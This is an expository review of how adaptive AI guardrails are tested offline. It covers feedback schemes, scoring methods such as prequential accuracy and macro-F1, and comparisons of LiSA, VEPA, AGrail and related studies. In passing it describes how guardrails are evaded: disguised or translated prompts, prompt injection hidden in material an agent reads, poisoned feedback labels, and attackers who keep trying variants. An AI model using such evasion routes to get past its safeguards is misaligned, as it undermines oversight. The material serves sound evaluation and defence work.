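# Offline simulation as evidence for safety systems that learn during deployment

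## Adaptive safeguards and the parts of a deployment simulation

An adaptive safeguard allows or refuses an AI model's inputs, outputs or actions, and updates itself from experience after release. Developers mostly test these safeguards offline. They feed benchmark cases to the safeguard one after another, as if the cases were arriving live, generate corrections by rule from the benchmark's answer key, and check whether the safeguard's decisions improve. The more closely the simulated parts of the test match real conditions, the better the test predicts how the safeguard will behave in real use.

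### What a guardrail decides

Most adaptive safeguards are guardrails, which check what passes between an AI system and its surroundings and either allow or refuse it. A chatbot's guardrail screens users' messages and the model's replies. An agent is a language model that can call tools, send messages and change records, and its guardrail screens each action before the agent carries it out. A false allow lets through a case that the guardrail should have refused, which may leak a secret or set off a harmful action, while a false refusal blocks legitimate work.

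Whether a safeguard should allow an action often depends on local circumstances. In an example from *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), an agent is allowed to email a project file to an authorised manager, but emailing the same file to an outsider may break company policy. Organisations seldom write down all such rules before release, and conditions change afterwards. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers keep changing the prompts, tools and data sources of agents in commercial use, while attackers and ordinary users change their habits. A fixed guardrail can become much less effective as a result. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that LlamaGuard-8B, a well-known guardrail model, caught 72% of a set of plainly worded unsafe requests, but between 12% and 50% when the same requests were disguised in three ways that its training had not covered.

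### How a safeguard learns after release

One way to keep up is to retrain the classifier. AdaptiveGuard computes how far each new input lies from its training data and, when an input exceeds a set distance, updates a small share of the model's weights without waiting for a user to complain. Other systems rely on people to start retraining. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the security company Sangfor first confirm failures that appear in live traffic or that customers report.

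Another design leaves the model's weights unchanged and builds up a memory of written rules. Before each decision, software retrieves the rules that look relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. One rule in the LiSA guardrail (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) allows people in confidential roles to still share public information, such as an event's schedule. The model has to interpret the rule each time, so the rule's effect on a new case is hard to predict.

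VEPA avoids that difficulty by using an executable policy. It turns each action into a record with fixed fields (who acts, what data, which recipient, with what authorisation), and each rule is a condition on those fields. Under one such rule, for instance, the system refuses if the data are confidential and the recipient is external. To update the policy, a language model proposes adding, deleting or rewriting a rule, splitting one that is too broad, or merging two that overlap. An ordinary program then rejects any edit that would leave two rules giving opposite answers on the same event. The rules always give the same answer for the same field values, but a language model still fills in the fields and can misread the case.

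### One case through the loop

Suppose an agent at an insurance company is about to email a client's claim file to a repair firm. The guardrail blocks the email because it has a rule against sending confidential data outside the company. This is an error, because the firm works for the insurer under contract. The employee who gave the agent its task may send a report, which is a correction that identifies the case and gives the right answer. The employee may also just email the file by hand without reporting the error, in which case the guardrail has no correction to learn from.

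If a report comes in, it waits with the others for the next update, which LiSA, for example, carries out once a day. The update might split the old rule in two, so that claim files can go to outside firms under contract but to nobody else outside. The next morning, the agent sends a second file to the same firm and the guardrail allows it, so a single report has changed decisions on cases that nobody reported. Learning is meant to have this effect, but it is also risky. If the update had let claim files go to any outside firm, it would have fixed one false refusal but made many false allows possible. Some designs therefore wait before applying a new rule. With VEPA's default settings, a rule with no evidence against it needs at least 13 supporting cases before it can decide anything, and a single contradiction raises the requirement to about 32.

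### The four parts of a simulation

An offline simulation keeps the safeguard and replaces the rest of the loop with four artificial parts. The stream supplies the cases and fixes their order. The report generator determines which decisions are reported and what label each report carries. It uses an answer key, so it can be set to correct every error, correct half of them, or give one report in ten the wrong label. The update schedule sets how long reports wait and when the updated safeguard takes over. The score determines which decisions count and how the errors are combined into a number.

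In live use, customers and attackers supply the cases, whoever happens to notice an error reports it, and engineers decide when to release an update. The score represents the harm or delay that each decision causes. A simulation can therefore mislead even with a good safeguard, because any of these four parts may differ from its live counterpart.

The answer key does let a simulation score every decision, including those that drew no report. On live traffic, an evaluator can compute the error only for cases whose correct labels are known, and only once those labels arrive, as *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) notes.

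### Prequential and held-out scores

A safeguard that keeps changing has no single error rate, so the evaluator has to choose which version to score and on which cases. Prequential evaluation scores the safeguard's decision on each case before the safeguard receives the correct label and learns from it. The result after n cases is the share of the n decisions that were correct, each made by the version running at the time. Held-out evaluation sets aside a fixed group of cases that the safeguard never learns from and scores the current version on all of them, usually after each update.

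Five cases are enough to distinguish the two. Suppose a guardrail starts out allowing everything and receives a correction immediately after each error. The held-out set has five other emails to outside recipients, and the guardrail should refuse the three with client files and allow the two with public documents.

| Case in the stream | Right answer | Decision | Rule after the case | Prequential accuracy so far | Held-out accuracy |
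|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | Allow everything | | 2 of 5 |
| 1. Client file to a stranger | Refuse | Allow | Refuse everything sent outside | 0 of 1 | 3 of 5 |
| 2. Client file to a stranger | Refuse | Refuse | No change | 1 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| 3. Public brochure to a customer | Allow | Refuse | Refuse client files sent outside | 1 of 3 | 5 of 5 |
| 4. Price list to a customer | Allow | Allow | No change | 2 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
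| 5. Client file to a stranger | Refuse | Refuse | No change | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The same run scores 60% by the prequential method and 100% on the held-out set, and both figures are correct. The prequential score is lower because it includes the errors that people met while the guardrail was still learning, whereas the held-out score measures only the guardrail they have at the end. The held-out score also depends on which cases the evaluator put in the set. If the evaluator replaced one of the three client files with a file for a repair firm under contract, which the guardrail should allow, the same guardrail would score 4 of 5.

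*Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug et al., 2022) calls the prequential method the most common in practice and the more pessimistic of the two, because it counts the poor early decisions. An evaluator can reduce this effect by scoring only a recent window of decisions or by giving older ones less weight. (Some authors call only these versions "prequential" and call the plain running average "test-then-train".) The headline figures for LiSA and VEPA are not directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues report held-out scores for LiSA, while Nguyen and colleagues report cumulative prequential scores for VEPA.

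### Macro-F1

Both groups measure performance with macro-F1 instead of plain accuracy. Its ingredients are precision and recall. For the answer "refuse", precision is the share of the guardrail's refusals that were right, and recall is the share of cases deserving refusal that it did refuse. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is computed separately for "refuse" and "allow", and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two. In the five-case stream, three cases should have been refused. The guardrail refused three cases, two of them correctly, so precision, recall and F1 for "refuse" are all 2/3. For "allow" they are all 1/2. Macro-F1 on the stream is therefore about 0.58, while on the held-out set at the end it is 1.0.

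Averaging in this way stops a guardrail from getting a high score by always giving the more common answer. It also treats the two answers as equally important, however much harm the errors do, so a leaked medical record and a delayed brochure enter the formula in the same way.

Macro-F1 also depends heavily on the mix of safe and unsafe cases. A guardrail that catches 90% of unsafe cases and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones has a macro-F1 of 0.90 on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. If only one case in a hundred is unsafe, the same error rates give a macro-F1 of about 0.55, because wrong refusals far outnumber correct ones. Two of the three benchmarks in the VEPA study are split almost exactly in half, but live traffic may not be.

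"Macro-F1" here means the plain average of the per-class F1 scores, but the name is also used for a second formula. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) describes this second formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes first and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the one-in-a-hundred example, it gives 0.68 instead of 0.55. The paper shows that the gap between the two formulas can reach 0.5 and that they can rank the same classifiers differently.

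### Replay and reaction

Simulations differ in where the stream comes from and in whether the safeguard's actions change it. Benchmark replay uses cases that researchers wrote or collected for testing. Nguyen and colleagues chose it so that every method would face the same agent behaviour in the same order with the same feedback. This allows a clean comparison between methods, but gives little evidence about whether the cases resemble any particular company's traffic.

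One way to simulate deployment is to replay production logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. The aim was to forecast how the model would behave, and no part of the set-up learned from reports, but the method would work equally well for a guardrail. Each case is realistic up to the cut, but the logs can't show how the user would have responded to the new reply, because the user never saw it.

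A reactive simulator is meant to fill this gap by producing a response to each decision. If a guardrail refuses an email, a simulated agent might try another route, or a simulated employee might rephrase the request or give up. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a reactive simulator for coding agents, in which a second language model generates the tools' response to each call. When that model had access to the code repository as it stood at the time, a store of past tool responses and some other aids, an automated judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would be guesswork. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%. An employee's reaction to a refusal is probably harder to simulate than a file system, because the simulator has no equivalent of the repository to consult.

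### What a simulation may have to support

People draw at least five kinds of conclusion from these tests:

- the level of performance: how many errors the safeguard will make in use;
- the ranking of methods: which of several safeguards will make fewer;
- the speed of adaptation: how many reports or updates it takes to correct a new kind of error;
- stability under bad reports: how far wrong corrections will damage later decisions;
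- the worst case: how often, or how badly, the safeguard can fail on rare or hostile cases.

Evidence for one of these may not support another, a point that recent work on evaluation makes in general terms. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues to judge a test against a particular claim, including whether the result carries over to other settings. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns against averaging separate strands of evidence into one risk score, because a strong strand can hide a serious weakness.

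Estimates of level and ranking are the most likely to differ in accuracy. If the benchmark cases are too easy for every method, all the scores will be too high, but the order may still be right. Williams and colleagues could check both kinds of claim after release. Their simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in the rate of some misbehaviour. But for one misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The simulation was therefore a good guide to whether a new model would do better or worse, but it could have badly misled someone planning how many incidents to staff for.

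Rankings in turn depend on the quality of the reports. Kim and colleagues compared, among other methods, a memory of individual corrected cases with a memory of general rules. With correct reports, the general rules scored clearly higher, with a macro-F1 of 0.936 against 0.891 for the individual cases. When the researchers raised the flip rate, the probability that a simulated report has the wrong label, to 20%, the general rules lost their lead, scoring 0.857 against 0.863. That difference is too small to show that the individual cases work better at this flip rate.

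Prequential scores seem well suited to measuring how fast a system adapts, but they can mislead badly. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers that learn from a stream of photographs in time order. A program that ignored the pictures and repeated the last correct label scored 50% on a task with 10,788 possible labels, because photographs of the same landmark tended to arrive together. A classifier that trained only on the latest images scored 82% on the next ones but 5% on a test of what it had retained from the whole stream. A guardrail facing a burst of near-identical attacks could earn a high score in the same way. AdaptiveGuard's evaluation measures speed of adaptation and retention separately. Yang and colleagues report a median of two update steps to reach the best defence against a new attack, and an F1 of 85%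 on familiar inputs after the updates.

Claims about the worst case are the hardest to support with a replayed stream, whatever its size. OpenAI states that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, even with about 1.3 million conversations to draw on. Benchmarks are far smaller. ATBench, one of the three in the VEPA study, has 497 cases that a guardrail should refuse. A guardrail that refused all of them could still wrongly allow up to 0.6% of unsafe cases, at the usual 95% confidence level, and this assumes that the benchmark cases are a random sample of the unsafe cases in deployment. Attackers try variations until one gets through, so an error rate measured on a fixed stream puts no limit on what they will find.

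## How current studies simulate a guardrail's deployment

The published tests of adaptive guardrails from 2025 and 2026 all replay benchmark cases while the guardrail learns, and they differ most in the feedback it receives. In LiSA's test, a program reports every error. In VEPA's, a program reveals the right answer for a random half of all cases, including those the guardrail got right. Other groups replace user reports with a detector or a second language model. The LiSA and VEPA studies share four authors and use the same lightweight guardrail model, yet their results differ on how LiSA compares with the older guardrail that Luo, Dai and colleagues introduced in *AGrail* (2025).

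### Reports of every error

Kim and colleagues test LiSA on three benchmarks. In PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, the guardrail must judge whether sharing certain information is appropriate, including in ambiguous cases where a small change of context changes the answer. AgentHarm covers harmful tasks given to agents. The guardrail receives 50 cases a day for ten days on the two privacy benchmarks, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. At the end of each day, a program reports every case the guardrail got wrong, and the guardrail updates its memory before the next day. The researchers then score it on a fixed held-out set of 500 cases (116 for AgentHarm). They keep all variants of a scenario on the same side of the split, so the held-out set contains no near-copies of the daily cases.

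Kim and colleagues call this feedback sparse because correct decisions produce no report. However, every error is reported. Without memory, the guardrail model has a macro-F1 of 0.818. If its accuracy is similar, a 50-case day would produce about nine reports at first, and fewer as the guardrail improves.

To simulate mistaken users, the program flips the label on each report with a probability of 10% or 20%. There are only two labels and every reported decision was wrong, so a flipped label always matches the guardrail's own decision. If the guardrail wrongly refused an email, the flipped report gives "refuse" as the right answer. A real user would have little reason to send such a report. Users are more likely to complain by mistake about a correct decision, which never happens in the simulation.

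### LiSA's evidence gate

LiSA keeps two kinds of written rule, broad and local. After each day's stream, a stronger language model, Gemini-3.1-pro, reads all the new reports and writes at most three broad rules. Software merges broad rules that mean nearly the same thing. It also groups similar past cases, and where a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" cases, it writes local rules that describe what separates them. In one such group, telling other people about a lecture a friend attended was mostly acceptable when the lecture was an interfaith dialogue, but not when it involved a fringe group.

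A broad rule must pass an evidence gate before it reaches the guardrail model. LiSA counts the rule's supports (labels that agree with it) and contradictions (labels that disagree). The rule's reliability, θ, is the probability that it gives the right answer on a new case. LiSA initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After s supports and c contradictions, the distribution of θ is Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The rule's confidence is the 5th percentile of this distribution, which is the value that θ exceeds with 95% probability. The rule passes if its confidence is at least 0.55.

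When there are no contradictions, the quantile has a simple formula:

confidence = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

One support gives a confidence of 0.22, four give just under 0.55, and five give 0.61, so an uncontradicted rule needs five supports. A rule with one contradiction needs about seven, and a rule with five contradictions needs about 15. Plain accuracy would be the same for an uncontradicted rule whether it had one support or fifty. But the formula treats all supports as independent, so five reports that repeat one misunderstanding count as much as five separate observations.

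LiSA's gate is weaker than it looks because of how the starting counts are set. A new rule starts with one support for every report from that day that carries the label the rule recommends, whatever the report was about. If five reports in a day each correct an unrelated false refusal, a new rule that recommends "allow" starts with five supports and passes at once, even if only one of the reports concerned the rule's subject. Local rules do not have to pass the gate at all, and a single "refuse" case in a group of "allow" cases is enough to create them.

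On the last day, LiSA's macro-F1 averaged over the three benchmarks was 0.962 with correct reports, 0.933 with 10% flips and 0.917 with 20% flips. AGrail scored 0.857, 0.846 and 0.832. Removing LiSA's gate barely changed its average when the reports were correct (0.959), but with 20% flips it lowered the score from 0.917 to 0.854. With a gate that used plain accuracy, the score was 0.883. Removing the local rules lowered the score to 0.931 even with correct reports. Using the lightweight guardrail model instead of Gemini-3.1-pro to write the broad rules had a larger effect, lowering the score to 0.915.

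### Labels for half of all cases

Nguyen and colleagues tested VEPA on recorded agent trajectories, which are logs of the steps an agent took. Their three benchmarks, ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench, contain 3,293 cases in total. The researchers shuffled the cases, divided them into rounds, and after each round revealed the right answers for a random half of its cases. This is more like an audit, in which reviewers check a random sample of decisions, than like complaints from users.

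VEPA's own evidence gate suits this kind of feedback. Its rules are conditions on fixed fields, so software can find exactly which labelled cases a rule covers and count only those, excluding unrelated reports. As its standard of proof, LiSA requires a 95% probability that a rule is right more than 55% of the time, whereas VEPA requires at least an even chance that a rule is wrong less than 5% of the time. An uncontradicted VEPA rule needs 13 supporting cases, many of which can come from labels on correct decisions. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the counts may be too favourable, because some of the supporting cases may have prompted the rule. A stricter version would count only feedback that arrives after the rule exists.

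The main scores cover only the cases that VEPA's active rules decide. By the last round, these were about 80% of cases on ASSEBench-Safety and almost 90% on the other two benchmarks. The researchers scored every other method on the same subset. On a stream that mixed all three benchmarks, VEPA reached a cumulative prequential macro-F1 of 0.86, against 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail. On a longer, 20-round stream, the scores were 0.87, 0.83 and 0.79, in the same order. VEPA also scored highest on the full stream when a language model decided the cases that its rules did not cover. Shuffling gives every round of the mixed stream roughly the same mix of benchmarks, although Nguyen and colleagues present the stream as a test of shifting risks.

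Two further tests in the appendix vary the feedback. With labels for only 5% of cases, VEPA scored 0.79, LiSA 0.74 and AGrail 0.73. The other test corrupted 10% of the labels, all from prompt-injection cases, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. VEPA scored 0.83, 0.05 more than LiSA and 0.08 more than AGrail. The best competitor scored 0.81 and was probably one of the two conventional rule-learning programs in the comparison. This test is harder than flipping labels at random, but the researchers choose the wrong labels by a fixed recipe, whereas a real attacker could watch what VEPA learns and adjust.

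### Feedback without users

AGrail is designed to work without outside reports. The guardrail keeps a list of safety checks for each type of action, and two copies of one language model revise the list as they use it. The first copy retrieves the checks for similar past actions and adds, merges or rewrites some of them. The second carries out the checks, deletes any that seem redundant or wrong, and stores the rest. If the model misjudges a case, no outside report corrects it, and the mistake can stay in memory.

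Luo and colleagues also tested whether the order of cases matters, using a benchmark of access rules for web agents. Over three random orders, AGrail's accuracy was 99.1% ± 1.2 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72.8% ± 8.3 points with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. With a weak model, the order of cases alone can therefore change a guardrail's score by as much as the gap between many competing guardrails.

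AdaptiveGuard learns from prompts that its detector marks as unusual. Yang and colleagues transformed 1,050 unsafe prompts using ten attack methods and kept the 992 that the detector flagged. They held out 50 prompts of each type for testing and fed the rest to the guardrail one at a time, updating it with the correct label after each. They reset the model to its original state for each new attack type. In one extra run they used one model throughout without resetting it, and it caught every held-out attack. But they scored each type as the model learned it, so this run doesn't show whether the model still caught the first type after learning the tenth.

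The stream contained no harmless prompts, so a guardrail that learned to refuse everything unusual would have scored perfectly on the attacks. Yang and colleagues also checked the updated guardrail on ordinary English prompts. But one of the ten attacks was translation into Zulu, and that check would not show whether the guardrail had started to refuse harmless questions in Zulu.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included harmless requests from the start. Its guardrail stores pairs of conditions, one for blocking an attack and one for allowing a harmless request that resembles it. The researchers prepared this memory on five types of attack, then streamed requests for a sixth type in random order, half of them harmful and half harmless. A reviewer model from a different family judged each decision without seeing the benchmark's labels. The reviewer was a good substitute for the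 true labels on HarmBench, one of the two benchmarks, where using those labels instead changed the final F1 by at most 1.6 points.

Learning during the stream raised F1 in 11 of 12 tests, but also raised the false refusal rate in 11 of 12. In the most extreme case, a persuasion attack on agents, the share of harmful tasks allowed fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, while false refusals rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. If only 100 of 10,000 live requests were harmful, the updated guardrail would, at these rates, stop 39 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 1,180 more harmless ones. The real increase in false refusals would probably be smaller, because most live requests look less like attacks than the benchmark's harmless ones do. Even so, a stream split equally between harmful and harmless requests makes this trade look much better than it would be in most deployments.

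*A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Hu and Hooi, 2026) also uses a language model as the judge. Its system writes a new rule only when the judge finds that an attack has succeeded. A false refusal never leads to an update, so the feedback cannot correct excessive restrictions.

### The assumptions side by side

| Study | Who or what gives feedback | When | Errors in the feedback | Order of cases | Do decisions affect later cases? |
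|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSA (Kim and colleagues) | A program reports every error | End of each day | None, or 10% or 20% of labels flipped independently | Daily batches of benchmark cases | No, but they determine which cases draw reports |
| VEPA (Nguyen and colleagues) | A program labels a random half of all cases (as few as 5% in one test) | End of each round | None, 10% flipped independently, or wrong labels on prompt-injection cases | Shuffled | No |
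| AdaptiveGuard (Yang and colleagues) | A detector selects prompts and the answer key labels them | After each prompt | None | One attack type at a time | No |
| AGrail (Luo and colleagues) | The guardrail's own language models | During each decision | The models' own mistakes | Benchmark cases, shuffled in one test | Only within a task, in sandbox tests with a running agent |
| Membrane (Choi and colleagues) | A reviewer model | After each decision | The reviewer's mistakes | Random, with one new attack type per stream | No |
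| Hu and Hooi | A judge model | After each response | The judge's mistakes | Fixed, one attack family at a time | No |

No study in the table uses feedback from real users, and none lets a refusal change what an attacker or employee tries next. Kim and colleagues are the most explicit about such gaps. They write that live reports may arrive late, share causes, contain systematic errors and follow changing norms, and they present their results as controlled evidence for LiSA's mechanism. Nguyen and colleagues leave stronger defences against targeted false feedback and changing traffic to future work. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their streams draw each attack's harmless counterpart from pairs prepared in advance, whereas a live system would have to produce it. Yang and colleagues discuss their choice of attacks, settings and base model, but not the lack of harmless prompts in their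 stream. Luo and colleagues list limitations of AGrail's models and tools, but not of its tests.

### Why the two studies disagree

With 10% of labels flipped, LiSA performs much better than AGrail in the LiSA study, but the two perform equally well in the VEPA study. The two studies differ in the same way under the other conditions.

| Study and condition | LiSA | AGrail | LiSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
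| Kim and colleagues, correct reports | 0.962 | 0.857 | 0.105 |
| Same study, 10% flips | 0.933 | 0.846 | 0.087 |
| Same study, 20% flips | 0.917 | 0.832 | 0.085 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, mixed stream, correct labels | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Same study, 10% flips | 0.76 | 0.77 | −0.01 |
| Same study, labels for 25% of cases | 0.76 | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| Same study, labels for 5% of cases | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
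| Same study, 20 rounds | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

Wrong labels can't be the main cause, because the gap between the studies is just as wide when all the labels are correct. The amount of feedback doesn't explain the gap either. If the mixed stream used all 3,293 cases in ten rounds, each round provided about 165 labels, compared with about nine reports on LiSA's first day. But cutting the labels to 5% of cases, or about 165 over the whole stream, did not restore LiSA's lead.

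The kind of feedback is a more likely cause. If a guardrail gets 80 of 100 cases right, it receives 20 reports under Kim and colleagues' scheme, all about errors. With 10% of labels flipped, two of those reports wrongly mark a mistake as correct. Under Nguyen and colleagues' scheme, the guardrail receives 50 labels, about 40 of them on correct decisions. Five labels are wrong, and about four of those mark a correct decision as a mistake.

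LiSA's starting counts may also work badly with large, mixed batches. Suppose a round brings 40 corrections, 24 to "allow" and 16 to "refuse". A new "allow" rule starts with 24 supports and 16 contradictions, which gives it a confidence of about 0.47, and a new "refuse" rule starts lower still. The gate would then hold back every broad rule from that round, however good the rules were. A batch of eight or nine corrections is more likely to lean heavily one way by chance and let a rule through. Nguyen and colleagues say they followed LiSA's published design, so this could have happened in their runs, but neither study tests the explanation.

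The two studies also use different cases. LiSA's local rules are meant for ambiguous situations, which the privacy benchmarks deliberately include. Removing those rules lowered LiSA's score by 0.031 in its own study, nearly a third of its lead over AGrail. AGrail may also have had a stronger model updating its memory in the second study. Nguyen and colleagues used Gemini-3.1-pro to update the memories of both LiSA and AGrail, while Kim and colleagues mention that model only for LiSA and one other baseline. LiSA's score fell by 0.047 when a weaker model updated its memory, so the choice of model could matter for AGrail too.

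The VEPA study's cumulative scores probably narrow the gap further, because they include the early rounds, before the methods have had time to diverge. If one method's lead in accuracy grows steadily from zero, its lead in the cumulative score is only about half its lead at the end. Nguyen and colleagues also leave out the cases that VEPA's rules do not cover, which may include many of the ambiguous cases where LiSA's local rules help most.

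Small differences within the VEPA study mean little, because LiSA's and AGrail's scores in the tests with fewer labels had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.07 across the five runs. The two guardrails are best regarded as performing about equally well under those conditions, and LiSA as clearly better under the conditions of its own study.

VEPA's lead over LiSA may depend on the test in the same way. If users reported only errors, a VEPA rule would need 13 reported errors of the kind it covers, because correct decisions would add no support. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this. Current studies therefore don't show that VEPA would beat LiSA at a company that relies on complaints, or that LiSA would beat AGrail at one that audits a random sample.

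An experiment could separate these explanations by running all three guardrails on both groups of benchmarks, under both feedback schemes, and scoring every case. If LiSA's lead over AGrail returned whenever the feedback consisted of error reports, the feedback would be the main cause. If the lead appeared only on the privacy benchmarks, the main cause would be the cases themselves.

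## When replay reproduces live behaviour

Under strict conditions, replaying a log can give a learning system the same experience, on average, as running it live. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2011) proves this for systems that choose news articles and compares the results with live traffic at Yahoo!. Its conditions are a useful standard for guardrail benchmarks, which meet only some of them.

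### Choosing a news article

In 2009, Yahoo!'s front page highlighted one story for each visitor. Editors kept a pool of about 20 articles, and software chose among them. This is a contextual bandit problem. For each visitor, the system receives some details (the context), picks one of K actions, and gets a reward, here 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Its data don't include whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. To learn about new articles, it has to show some that look less promising, which reduces clicks in the short run.

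The missing payoffs make offline testing difficult. A log that records a visitor ignoring a football story doesn't show how the same visitor would have reacted to an election story. An evaluator could build a model of visitors to fill the gaps, but any error in the model would bias the test.

### The replay method

Li and colleagues avoid a model by using a log from visits where software chose each article at random, with equal probabilities. The evaluator then goes through the log in order:

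1. Take the next event, which consists of the visitor's details, the article shown and whether the visitor clicked.
2. Give the tested system the visitor's details and let it choose an article.
3. If its choice matches the log, reveal whether the visitor clicked, let the system learn from this, and count the event in the score.
4. If its choice differs, discard the event and leave the system's memory unchanged.

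Suppose there are two articles, A and B. The tested system shows A first, shows the same article again after a click, and switches to the other article after a visitor ignores the one shown.

| Event | Article in the log | Click? | System's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Yes | A | Discard |
| 2 | A | No | A | Keep, then switch to B |
| 3 | A | Yes | B | Discard |
| 4 | B | Yes | B | Keep, then stay with B |
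| 5 | B | No | B | Keep, then switch to A |
| 6 | B | No | A | Discard |

The evaluator keeps three events, one of which has a click, so the estimated click rate is 1/3. The system learns nothing from events 1 and 3 because it would not have seen those clicks in live use.

### Why the method works

A history is the list of kept visitors, choices and payoffs. Li and colleagues proved that every possible history of a given length has the same probability in replay as in live use. Any average computed from the history therefore has the same expected value in both. This holds even for systems whose early choices determine what they learn later.

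The full proof, in Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proceeds by induction. Before the first event, both histories are empty and so identical. Now suppose that the probabilities match up to some history h. Let D(x, r) be the probability that the next visitor has details x and would respond to article a with payoff r, and let π(a | x, h) be the probability that the system chooses a. The next live event then has probability

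D(x, r) × π(a | x, h)

In replay, the log must also contain the article that the system chose, which happens with probability 1/K. The probability of keeping the event is therefore

D(x, r) × π(a | x, h) × 1/K

The factor 1/K is the same for every visitor, article and history, so discarding events does not favour any of them. The kept events therefore have the same probabilities as live events, and the match between replay and live behaviour extends by one step.

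The proof depends on three conditions:

- **Independent, identically distributed events.** Each visitor is a separate draw from the same unchanging population.
- **Randomised logging.** The logging policy, which is the rule that chose the recorded actions, must give every action a chance.
- **No influence on later events.** Showing an article to one visitor does not affect who arrives next or how they respond.

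Suppose the old system showed football stories only to football fans. A new system that showed football to everyone would match the log only on fans, so replay would greatly overestimate its click rate. Randomised logging avoids this problem, even if it doesn't choose every action with equal probability. If the log records the probabilities, the evaluator can use rejection sampling, which randomly drops some events with the more common actions until every action is equally likely. This discards more of the log.

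Many evaluations skip the randomisation. In *Exploitation Over Exploration*, Pires, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) describe simple replay of historical logs as the dominant way to test bandit algorithms in recommendation. In their own offline tests, a learner that never explored matched or beat exploring learners on about 90% of datasets. They conclude that the tests are biased against exploration. This is plausible, but exploration may also have helped little on some of the datasets, and the study has no live results to test either explanation.

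The third condition excludes tasks in which each action changes the next situation, although *Towards Data-Driven Offline Simulations for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adapts replay to some of them.

Even when all three conditions hold, the result of a single replay can be far from the average. Li and colleagues describe a system whose first visitor determines, with equal probability, whether it always shows an article that everyone clicks or one that nobody clicks. Its expected click rate is 50%, but every run gives 0% or 100%, however long the log. A guardrail that learns a bad rule from its first few reports could have a milder version of this problem. When 20% of labels were flipped, Kim and colleagues found that LiSA's final macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 0.025 across five runs, or 0.044 without its evidence gate. A company deploys a guardrail once, so the spread between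 runs matters as well as the average.

### The comparison with live traffic

Li and colleagues first tested replay on a fixed sequence of choices. For ten days in November 2009, one group of Yahoo! visitors saw the article with the highest estimated click rate, updated every five minutes. The researchers replayed the same choices on about 40 million events from a second group, who saw random articles. The replayed and live click rates were very close each day.

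To get this agreement, the researchers had to count a visitor's consecutive views of one article as a single view. Live visitors often saw the same winning article several times, and they were probably less likely to click on it with each repeat. Visitors in the random group usually saw a different article on each visit.

They then compared three learning systems. One showed everyone the most popular article, another showed the most popular article within each of 18 age and gender groups, and the third predicted clicks from each visitor's details. The live click rates also reflected business rules missing from the log, such as having to show a certain article at a certain time. For each system and day, the researchers divided the replayed click rate by the live one. If replay affects two systems equally, their ratios should rise and fall together, and a line fitted to one system's ratios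 plotted against the other's should have a slope near 1.

| Systems compared | Period | Daily views per system | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular overall and most popular by group | 16 days in 2009 | About 2 million | 1.019 |
| Most popular overall and individual predictions | 18 days in 2010 | 2 to 3 million | 1.113 |

These results support using replay to compare systems, but they provide little evidence of how accurately it estimates the level of performance, because the business rules changed the live level from day to day. The slope of 1.113 also suggests caution when two systems perform similarly. If the fitted line passes near the origin, replay favoured one of the two systems by about 11% relative to the other. That difference is almost as large as the 12.5% gain in clicks that Li and colleagues reported in 2010, when they used replay to compare a new algorithm with one that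 ignored visitors' details.

The live test was also easier than many deployments because all three systems learned from the separate group of visitors who saw random articles. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence about systems that learn only from the results of their own choices, even though the proof covers such systems too.

### Time acceleration

With K actions, replay keeps one event in K on average, so with Yahoo!'s 20 articles it discards 95% of the log. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (Nicol, Mary and Preux, 2014) showed that this is a serious problem when the system is still learning. A log of T events tests only about the first T/K steps, when the system has had less time to improve.

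A longer log does not make up for the events that replay discards, because news articles last between a few hours and two days and the extra events would concern other articles. With 20 articles in the pool, a full day of logged traffic gives the tested system only as much experience as it would get from 72 minutes of the same traffic live. With K articles in the pool, the world in effect changes K times faster in replay than in reality.

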